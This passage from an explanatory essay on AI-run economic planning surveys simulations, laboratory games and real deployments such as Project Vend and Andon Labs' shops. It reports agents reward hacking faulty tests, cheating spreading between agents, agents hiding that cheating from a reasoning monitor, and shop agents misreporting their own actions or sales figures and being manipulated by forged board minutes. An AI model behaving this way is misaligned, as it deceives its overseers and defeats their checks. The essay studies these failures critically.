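| Electricity dispatch | Power at the meter | Inflated or misleading offers | Every five minutes |
| Insurer rule | Spending on care | Higher claims, generous definitions | Percentages unchanged since 2011 |
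| Hungarian margin cap | Purchase and shelf prices | Profits on other products | Repeated extensions, then repeal |
| EU reserve | Unused permits | None needed, because expectations move the count | Every year |
| Tuna harvest rule | Catch rates and young fish | Unreported catches | Every three years |

Control by formula is easier when the good itself can be measured, not just the spending on it. American insurers report medical spending to the dollar, but that figure doesn't show whether patients benefited. The grid operator PJM has an easier task because a megawatt-hour at a given place and time is the same whoever generates it, and a shortfall shows up on the grid within seconds. An AI planner would find few goods as uniform as electricity and could measure most others only by proxy.

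Evasion was hardest where the formula covered the whole activity. PJM's program controls nearly all the large plants in its region, so an owner can't avoid it by selling the same power nearby on easier terms. Hungary capped margins on only 30 kinds of food, so supermarket chains could still make money on the thousands of other products they sell. A planner for a whole economy could close that gap by applying its margin rule to everything. But then the chains would have less reason to bargain with suppliers over those other products too, and the insurers' problem would spread to the whole economy.

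Revisions worked best when they came only as fast as people could respond. Power stations can follow a new instruction in minutes, so PJM recalculates all day. A fishing company has to plan for boats and crews, so the tuna formula changes slowly and by a limited amount. An AI could recalculate every limit in the economy each night, but a steelworks would often do better with a slightly outdated limit it could rely on for ten years.

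## Simulations and laboratory experiments with AI planners

Researchers can let an AI system try out thousands of tax schedules in a simulated country, an experiment no government would allow on its citizens. They can also pay volunteers to play economic games under rules that an AI has designed.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

An early and well-known example is *The AI Economist* (2020), by a team at the software company Salesforce. A handful of AI agents moved around a small computer-generated landscape, gathering wood and stone, trading them and building houses for money. The more skilled agents earned more. An AI planner, which could see public information such as each agent's income and resources, taxed the agents' incomes and divided the revenue equally among them. The agents and the planner started with no knowledge of economics and learned by trial and reward.

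The planner's reward was total output multiplied by a measure of equality, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. An economy with an output of 100 and equality of 0.5 scores 50. One with an output of 80 and equality of 0.7 scores 56, so the planner would give up a fifth of output to raise equality from 0.5 to 0.7. The researchers chose this trade-off between output and equality, just as somebody would have to choose Parson's number for aversion to inequality.

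On this measure, the planner's tax schedule did 16% better than one based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates partly by how much less people earn when taxes go up. It did so even though the agents had learned to move income between tax years to reduce their bills. When paid volunteers played a simplified version of the game, however, the planner's schedule balanced output and equality only about as well as Saez's. The planner may have adapted its schedule to habits of the simulated agents that people don't share.

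A second paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), checked the method in very simple economies where theory gives an exact answer, and the planner found the right tax policy. The follow-up *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse using the AI's policies for real policymaking.

### Rules that players vote on

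DeepMind used a vote to set the objective for its "Democratic AI". In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), small groups of people played a game in which each player received coins and decided how many to pay into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among the players.

Suppose one player has 10 coins and pays in 5, while three others have 4 coins each and pay in all of them. The fund of 17 coins grows by 60% to 27.2. The three standard rules that the researchers tested would divide it like this:

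| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins paid in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

With equal shares, a player who pays in a coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, and contributions under that rule fell as the game went on.

The researchers recorded how people played, trained simulated players to imitate them, and had an AI search for the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players. New volunteers then tried both the AI's rule and the alternatives, and a majority preferred the AI's rule. It paid people mainly according to the share of their own coins they had put in, and almost nothing if they put in less than about half.

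This is better evidence than the Salesforce simulation because people voted on the result after playing under it. But a vote is also a proxy for how good a rule is. With three poorer players and one richer one, a rule can win by three to one just by taking from the richer player, who in this game can't leave, hide coins or lobby against the rule.

In 2025 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind published a follow-up study in which an AI hands out resources from a common pool and players decide how much to give back, with interest. If too many players keep what they receive, the pool runs down. An AI trained to maximise the players' total return learned to be more generous when the pool was full, and to give less for a while to players who had kept too much. It did better than the standard rules. The researchers then used its behaviour to write a similar but simpler rule that people could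 understand, and the players liked this version more.

That last step is encouraging for formula control because an AI can search for a good formula, and people can then adopt a readable version without leaving the AI in charge.

### Language models as tax planners

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated an economy in which the same small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, played both the tax planner and 100 workers. Each worker had a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who felt that high taxes punished success, and earning power based on American census data. The workers chose how many hours to work. Once every simulated tax year, the planner adjusted the rates in seven tax brackets, and the revenue went back to everyone in equal amounts.

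The planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the 2024 US federal rates. A systematic search starting from that schedule raised the margin to 114%.

These figures are weak evidence about real taxes for two reasons. First, the score divides each worker's wellbeing by that worker's current income before tax, so that poorer workers count for more. If wellbeing is the square root of income, a worker who earns 100 has a wellbeing of 10 and adds 0.1 to the score. If the same worker earns only 25, wellbeing falls to 5, but the worker adds 0.2. A planner could therefore raise its score by discouraging people from working. Second, workers lost a large part of their wellbeing if the language model rated the taxes as unsuited to their biographies. Some of the 93% may come only from pleasing characters whose opinions the researchers had written.

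The experiment is more informative about how often a planner should change taxes. When a tax year lasted 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best possible score. With 128 steps it reached 90%, and longer years did not raise the score further. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle into new hours, so a planner with shorter tax years judged each tax schedule before they had finished adjusting. Real people can take years to retrain or move house, so a planner that changed taxes every month would make the same mistake.

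Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. Among 100 workers, the leader changed almost every tax year, and the score jumped or drifted depending on who won. Nobody programmed the majority to exploit the minority, although human writing, on which the model was trained, contains many accounts of majorities doing so.

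*TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner that increased equality without a large loss of productivity, again in a simulation.

### A planner against two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a benchmark published by Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero in June 2026, compares planning with markets more directly than any other simulation. Each simulated world has 150 sectors, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner receives an estimate of demand with an average error of about 3%. It uses Leontief's equation to calculate how much every sector should produce, then adjusts the plan to fit capacity and puts essential goods first.

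In the first market, 140 firms decide what to supply, and over ten rounds prices rise with shortages and fall with surpluses. The second is similar but has smoother prices and a larger reserve supply. A separate program then adds up eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, poor quality, corruption, rights violations and pollution, into a single loss score, where lower is better.

| Worlds | Planner | First market | Second market |
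|---|---|---|---|
| Ten main worlds | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five test worlds | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 100 extra worlds | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The planner won in every world. In the main and test worlds, it also beat the second market under all 25 ways of weighting the harms. Fernández Salguero then had a program search for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption, bad data and other problems that would make the planner lose. It came closest in a world with too little capacity, where the planner's loss was 96% of the second market's under one weighting.

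A result this lopsided usually means that something is wrong with the comparison, as Fernández Salguero himself says. His program assigned the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, so a typical world had 61 sectors (40.7%) with no firm, close to the 59 expected by chance (150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰). No firm could enter an empty sector however high its price rose, although filling such gaps is one of the things markets do best.

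Adding the missing firms would not be enough to make the first market realistic. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 78% of essential demand unmet, compared with 8% for the planner. If essential sectors lacked firms as often as other sectors did, and the empty ones supplied nothing, the sectors that did have firms must still have left more than 60% of demand unmet.

Several other features favour the planner:

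- The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no test could ever find one.
- The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods to 94% of demand where capacity allows. The markets have no equivalent, and shortages of essentials tend to weigh heavily in the loss.
- The scoring program compares the planner's total output with what households want, although other industries use up part of that output. In the earlier economy of electricity and steel, it would have credited households with all 100 units of electricity when they received 90.

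The benchmark also tests whether people would lie to the planner about their needs. Those who exaggerated by 15% to 140% ended up worse off than if they had told the truth, because the planner compared reports with an independent estimate and fined people for large differences. But everyone in this test lied at once, which cancels much of the advantage of lying.

Under the published formula, however, one person can gain by exaggerating a little. Suppose someone with average needs asks for 20% more while everybody else is honest, and the planner's estimate of that person's needs is exactly right. They receive 20% more, and the penalty is less than 2% of a normal allocation. The heavier fine starts only when a report is off by more than 24%. If everyone works this out, the planner's data will be wrong by about 20%.

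The benchmark is very weak evidence that planning beats markets. Its author calls it a research prototype and proposes a redesign in which planners and firms face the same production network, pay for their information and can both fail on rights. An independent team would design some of the test worlds. He expects the planner would win less often in the redesigned benchmark.

### Holding a level steady

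A planner also has to keep quantities near their targets month after month. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could do this in very simple 100-step games.

In one game, the model has to keep a level near a target. The level changes at random by between −5 and +3 each step, which lowers it by 1 on average, and the model can add any amount. Each unit it adds earns a point. If the level is more than 10 from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance from the target, so it loses 150 points a step when the level is 15 too high. The best policy is to add about one unit a step on average, and a program as simple as a thermostat could do it.

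Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each game ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models often played sensibly for tens of steps, and in some runs to the end. In other runs they began to repeat their earlier moves or add more and more, despite the mounting penalties. When a game had two quantities to manage, they tended to pursue one and neglect the other.

This failure differs from the one in the omitted-value theorem because the models' input included every penalty. It is weak evidence about current AI, since both models were small and are now old. A sensible planner would leave this kind of job to an ordinary control program anyway, perhaps one that a language model had written.

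### Sharing a lake

GovSim is the best-known test of whether AI agents can preserve a common resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit.

Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If they take 60, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80. After a second catch of 60, the remaining 20 tons grow to only 40, which is too little for a third catch of that size.

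Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for twelve months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. When a newcomer joined after three months with instructions to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33%. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did made the resource last longer.

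GovSim has no planner. In the fishery, an enforced resource cap of 50 tons would have kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing in every run. The experiment therefore gives some support to caps, but it doesn't show whether agents would agree to one.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents in a fishing simulation make their own laws. The study used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, though none was among the strongest available at the time. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, to cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel an agent. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law that passed stayed in force.

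Rehm ran three versions of the lake 40 times each, with and without laws. A run succeeded if the group lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled some members.

| Lake | Needed per round | Sustainable catch by the end | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 35 | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough on average | 35 | 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too little | 35 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

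Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons, that result could have been due to chance. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

The third lake resembles the sixth year of the growth target and the emissions cap, when no plan could satisfy every rule. Without extra supplies, the group could survive only by shrinking. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but almost always voted against it when they could see who would go.

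Rehm put the same expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent who would be expelled, and 55% of the time when the law postponed the expulsion until a future crisis, so that the preview showed no effects. Giving voters the full code didn't close the gap, although most of them described the expulsion correctly. If people vote in a similar way, they could approve a harsh formula for a planner in a good year and be horrified when it first applies to someone they know.

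Another version of the third lake gave the group a reserve of 100 units. The shortfall was at most 7 units a round when the lake was full, or 84 over twelve rounds, so the reserve could have covered all of it. The agents still succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, though they kept all five members in ten of those. When the models reasoned at length before acting, they also succeeded in 11 runs, but they expelled members in all 11. With one agent in charge and no vote, six runs succeeded.

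More capable models may still deplete shared resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. It also suggests checking what a social planner would have done in the same situation. If even the planner couldn't have sustained the resource, the agents' lack of cooperation didn't cause its depletion.

### Cheating that spreads

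Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by a route its designers did not intend, can pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code to give the wrong answer it expected.

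Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose members knew that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the shared record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. In another experiment, a note that an audit had overturned the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

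Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

Switching to a fresh agent also seemed to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

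These percentages depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. About four-fifths of the agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

An AI planner would create similar conditions if it published the methods of successful firms for others to copy. If AI managers had been able to read the false report that won a Soviet tank factory its prize in 1943, many of them might have filed similar ones by the next month. Vaid recommends that a system accept only work that has passed tests the agents can't see. For a cement works, that could mean counting a delivery only after an independent scale has weighed it.

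Another way to catch cheating is to read the reasoning that many AI models write out before they act, but this works only if the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. In a 2025 paper that Vaid cites, Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading this reasoning could detect reward hacking by coding agents. But when they made the monitor part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

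If a regulator fined AI managers whenever they mentioned padding costs in their logs, they would probably stop mentioning it but keep doing it. The regulator would do better to base fines on independent measurements and promise not to punish managers for what they write in their logs. That promise would be hard to keep if inspectors also used the logs to decide where to look, much as Soviet planners found it hard to see spare capacity without raising the target.

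### What the simulated worlds leave out

None of these experiments tests the hardest part of the calculation debate, because the researchers supply the goods, the production methods and usually the objective. Salesforce's agents build only houses, and Fernández Salguero's sectors never change their production methods. Nobody invents a product that the planner has no data about, so the experiments don't address Kiesling's objection about knowledge that doesn't exist yet.

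The simulated citizens can resist by working less or shifting their income, but they can't strike, emigrate, bribe an official or refuse to use the system. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives all its agents the same role and the same right to fish. In a real fishery, the owner of the biggest boats may also help write the rules.

Language models are still a poor substitute for people. The same paper cites a 2026 comparison of language models with twenty datasets on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly well. Karten and colleagues' planner had an extra advantage because the same model designed the taxes and determined how the workers felt about them, whereas a real planner would have to guess what people want.

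For these reasons, figures such as the 93% gain in welfare should not be applied to a real country. Findings that depend on timing or arithmetic are safer to generalise. A planner that evaluates a policy before people have finished adjusting to it will misestimate its effects, whoever the people are. DeepMind's method also reduces the problem by training on recorded human behaviour and then testing the result on new people. A city could try the method on something small, such as a water tariff for a few thousand households that had agreed to take part.

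The experiments on cheating apply more directly to an AI-run economy, because their agents don't represent people. If AI systems ran the firms under an AI planner, they would probably be later versions of the models that Vaid tested. It is less clear whether they would falsely report a cement delivery as readily as the tested models got round a faulty software test.

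## AI systems now making business and government decisions

A few AI systems already run real shops, where they have to pay for stock and customers can choose not to buy. Unlike most businesses, the companies behind these shops publish their failures, so the shops are useful evidence of what an AI does when given money and a target.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business, put a version of Claude named Claudius in charge of a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which the programmer Willison quoted in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work.

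In about a month the business's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount although almost all its customers worked there. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought most of its failures had clear fixes.

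Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and could collect payment before ordering. It also reported to an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales goals and forbade any price with a margin below 50%. This rule set a minimum margin, whereas the rules in Hungary and American health insurance limit how high margins can go. Claudius and Cash soon got around it.

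Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost more than discounts. On a $10 item, a 20% discount loses $2 and a refund loses the full $10. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also misstated how far it was from its $15,000 quarterly sales target by about $64, a calculation a spreadsheet would have done correctly.

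The shops, by then in three cities, still began to make money, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash. One of the most effective changes was a checklist that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Cash was little help partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. An AI economic planner audited by a copy of itself would also have this weakness.

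People could and did overrule both agents. Claudius could not pay suppliers without a person's approval. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents supported the idea until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, when the vote had only been about what to name the AI chief executive, and the project's overseers had to put Cash back in charge.

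Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to break the system. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the agent as quickly manipulated. It gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and ended more than $1,000 in the red. When Cash arrived to restore prices, a reporter forged board minutes suspending its powers, and the agents accepted them. A national planner would need a much better way to check who was changing its objective.

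Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, ordinary business training might fix a lot of them. The customers were also colleagues who enjoyed tricking the machine, and the later profits may be partly due to them getting bored and doing it less.

### Andon Labs' shops

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna chose what to sell and at what price. It made mistakes with the staff's schedules, and it bought too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit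 within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Early on, the shop had taken in only about $2,000.

Luna advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and hired them. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that they greet customers and restock shelves. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay regardless of Luna's mistakes. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about its own actions, monitored employees and accidentally tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Software wrote that entry, so it is weak evidence about the details.

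Andon Labs has since set up a similar café, where a lead agent oversees other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Fortune, 2026), which is true of their daily running, but people chose the goal, signed the lease and can close the shop. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, co-founder Axel Backlund says they want to understand how AI models behave. This gives them a reason to leave mistakes that an ordinary owner would correct, and the shops probably lose more money than supervised ones would. However, some customers come only because an AI runs the place.

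### Planning inside Walmart and Amazon

Much larger companies let software make narrower decisions. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski used such companies to make one of the best-known cases for economic planning in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). They argued that Walmart coordinates a flow of goods as large as some national economies without its departments and warehouses trading with one another at market prices.

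Comparing Walmart's revenue with Sweden's GDP overstates the company's economic size. Its revenue in the financial year to January 2025 was $681 billion, more than Sweden's GDP, but it had paid about $512 billion for the goods it sold. GDP counts only the value a country adds to the goods and services it buys from elsewhere, and by that measure Walmart contributes at most about $170 billion. Like a café chain, Walmart also plans with prices set in outside markets, so its success doesn't refute Mises's argument that planners need market prices.

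Software at Walmart's headquarters forecasts sales and works out orders for thousands of shops, while local managers deal with staff, customers and unexpected problems. Walmart has also used AI to negotiate. In *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), Remko Van Hoek and colleagues describe a trial in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers of things such as shop equipment. It reached agreement with 64% of them, in 11 days on average, and saved 1.5%. Walmart's buyers decided beforehand what the chatbot could offer, and it could not change their criteria for a good deal.

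Amazon's central system forecasts demand for more than 400 million products every day and orders much of the company's own stock. These products share limited warehouse space, which works like a resource cap. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024), by Carson Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon, proposes a way to allocate that space. One program forecasts a charge for space, and the program that orders stock treats the charge as a cost, although nobody pays it. If the charge is $3 a cubic foot, a toaster that takes up 2 cubic feet is worth ordering only if it is expected to earn more than $6.

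The charge is a shadow price, much as Kantorovich would have used it. In tests on Amazon's past data, the method earned more and kept closer to the space limits than standard methods did. But about 60% of items bought on Amazon come from independent sellers, who choose their own products and prices. Amazon influences them through fees and search rankings, so it combines a planned shop with a market it partly controls.

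Amazon's managers set the software's goals and can switch it off. American regulators allege that one of Amazon's pricing programs, Project Nessie, raised prices where it predicted other shops would follow, and brought in more than $1 billion. They also allege that Amazon turned the program off during big sales events, when shoppers and journalists were paying attention, and turned it back on afterwards. Amazon says the regulators misdescribe the program, which it stopped using years ago. If the allegation is right, people overrode the algorithm to protect the company rather than its customers.

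Overriding software is often a mistake. In a 2020 study, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran an experiment at a car parts retailer in which managers could change the stock levels that a program recommended. Their changes lowered profits by almost 6% overall but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. The managers probably knew things about newer products that weren't in the past sales data, which is roughly what Hayek would have predicted. An automated planner might therefore work better if people could overrule it on new goods but only rarely on established ones, such as salt and light bulbs.

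Researchers have also studied whether such technology moves decisions to headquarters, and found that it depends on the type of technology. In a survey of about a thousand manufacturers in the United States and Europe, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2014) found that software that gave plant managers better information was associated with more local decision-making, while networks that made it easier to consult headquarters were associated with less. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard (2004) found that when American trucking companies installed computers that recorded how people drove, drivers became less likely to own their trucks. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, in which control moves to the centre once the centre can capture what local people know. Eva Labro and colleagues (2023) found that American factories that relied more on predictive software tended to make fewer of their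 own decisions.

Most of this evidence predates AI agents, and firms that choose to centralise may also be the ones that buy predictive software. The evidence moderately supports the idea that AI will centralise large companies, but it has little bearing on whether those companies will merge into one.

### Albania's minister and Australia's debts

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that government tenders would become free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people get official documents on a government website. The state's IT agency had built it with Microsoft. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so he held its legal authority.

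Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders, but his government did not explain what human oversight there would be. In the following months, the government did not identify any contract that Diella had awarded. Diella's only documented use is still as the website assistant.

Even if Diella worked and couldn't be bribed, it would solve only part of the problem, because the people who maintain it and write its inputs could still be corrupt. If officials write a specification for a bridge that only one company can meet, the AI will pick that company. In December 2025 a court placed the director of the IT agency that maintains Diella and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders.

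The United Arab Emirates was clearer about the limits when it announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an adviser from January 2026.

Much simpler software has had more power. From 2015 Australia's government used a formula, later known as Robodebt, to identify supposed overpayments of benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and honestly claimed benefits while out of work for the rest, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system then sent a demand for repayment, and the person had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

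The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Ministers and officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. But it ran until 2019, when a court challenge forced the government to concede. Either an AI or the officials could have spotted the flaw in the averaging within seconds, but the government had a reason to keep the scheme because it was supposed to save money.

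### Central banks

Setting interest rates looks like an ideal job for a formula, because central banks have few targets and plenty of data. In 1993 the economist John Taylor suggested one that fitted American policy fairly well:

interest rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. If inflation is 4% and the gap is 1%, the rate should be 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5%.

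The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes the interest rates that several such rules produce, but its committee is free to ignore them. In early 2022 the usual versions gave a rate above 5% while the actual rate was close to zero. The committee then raised rates very fast, and many economists think it had waited too long. But rules fitted to ordinary recessions could not have accounted for the lockdowns of spring 2020.

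In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021), published by Germany's central bank, Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer tested whether AI could find a better policy rule. They fitted a model to American data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a program by trial and reward to keep inflation and output near their targets. Measured by the size of the misses, its best rules did more than 43% better than the Fed's actual policy. But the comparison assumes that firms and households would have behaved the same way under the new rules. According to the Lucas critique, people change their behavior when policy changes, so the 43% is probably too high.

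More recent trials use language models, but only in simulations, with no control over real money and no vote on policy. Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai (2025) asked a general-purpose model to manage a bank's cash in a simulated payment system, and it held some back in case an urgent payment came up. Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair (2025) built AI versions of the members of the Fed's rate-setting committee and had them debate a rate decision. The simulated members disagreed more when the researchers added political pressure.

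Central banks routinely use AI to forecast inflation, read reports and find errors in data, but none lets an AI set its interest rate. The AI's output is advice, though it can have a good deal of influence. If a committee always sees one model's forecast first, the model's designers affect the decision even though no one gave them authority over it.

### Chinese proposals for AI planning

The most ambitious proposals come from China. The Economist reported in August 2026 that some Chinese economists, including people connected with state planning, think AI could fix the old failures of socialist economies. Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм*, a Russian retelling of the report, says that goods kept running short because Soviet planners could not analyse what people bought, and that AI could do this analysis. It also says Acemoglu concedes that AI could match supply and demand in real time. Acemoglu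 (2023) had described such planning as the hope behind "AI socialism" and argued against it.

The idea of using data and AI to plan an economy was circulating well before the current models. Conversable Economist (2023) quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicting that better data would bring planning back. *AI and Political Economy*, by Robson and Tosi, quotes and disputes the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that AI is the first real alternative to market signals. Kou (2018), in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗*, an essay from Fudan University, asked whether AI might bring communism closer by replacing labour in all large-scale production. Kou thought this would first require resolving the conflict between social production and private ownership, and told readers they could treat the essay as science fiction.

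Ma's own career shows why ownership matters. Even if companies have the data, in China the party can decide what they do with it. In November 2020, financial regulators halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant, two days before it was due and shortly after he had criticised them.

Predicting what shoppers will buy, which Walmart and Amazon already do well, is the easier part of planning. Such forecasts would have kept many unwanted tins out of Soviet shops, but they don't show how much steel should go to railways rather than hospitals, or which untested product to build a factory for. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) that central coordination works for standard operations and fails when technology is uncertain. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones,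 and about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving processes. Japan then fell behind when the technological frontier moved to software. Japan was a market economy, so the example is more about coordination among large firms than about planning, but an AI that learned from existing factories could easily have the same bias towards refining what they already do.

Not all Chinese economists share the enthusiasm. Xu Chenggang warned in Caixin Global's *Xu Chenggang* (2018) that success in a few advanced industries mattered less than the state of the whole economy, at a time when Chinese workers produced only 15–30% as much as the average in rich countries. The Economist argued that AI could become a political problem for the Chinese Communist Party because it will change society so deeply, according to Stenlund's *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti* (2026).

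The Chinese government demonstrably makes plans for AI, which is different from having AI make the plans. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 aims to get more work out of the country's existing computer hardware, because American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. The economist Cheng Shi, whose argument appears in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, expects state control of finance to help China win. Officials and bankers would decide where the money went, and AI would be one of the industries that received it.

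## Surveys, protests and votes: how people respond to limits

A plan works only if people go along with it, whether officials or an AI drew it up. Households have to accept the price of fuel, and workers have to turn up at the cement works. Surveys are the easiest way to find out whether they would, but people can approve of a limit in a survey without having to live under it.

### What people say about AI in government

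Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Its *European Tech Insights* reported that 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against. The question didn't specify what the AI would try to achieve, so some supporters may have been in favour mainly because they disliked their politicians.

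Americans' support for using AI depends on the task. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, about 70% said AI should have at least a small role in looking for benefit fraud, but about 60% said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an experiment closer to economic planning in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020). They told 572 people in Germany that the EU budget would be set by politicians, by an AI alone, or by politicians with an AI's help. People tended to see the AI acting alone as illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, but thought it less democratic. This gives some support to having an AI draft a plan and a parliament adopt it, although nobody in the experiment lost money under the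 budget.

People also accept a formula more readily if they can change its answer a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid participants to forecast students' test scores and offered them a statistical model. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, a limit of 2 points worked about as well as one of 10. A planner might therefore make fuel rationing much more acceptable by letting each household shift a small part of its allowance from one month to another.

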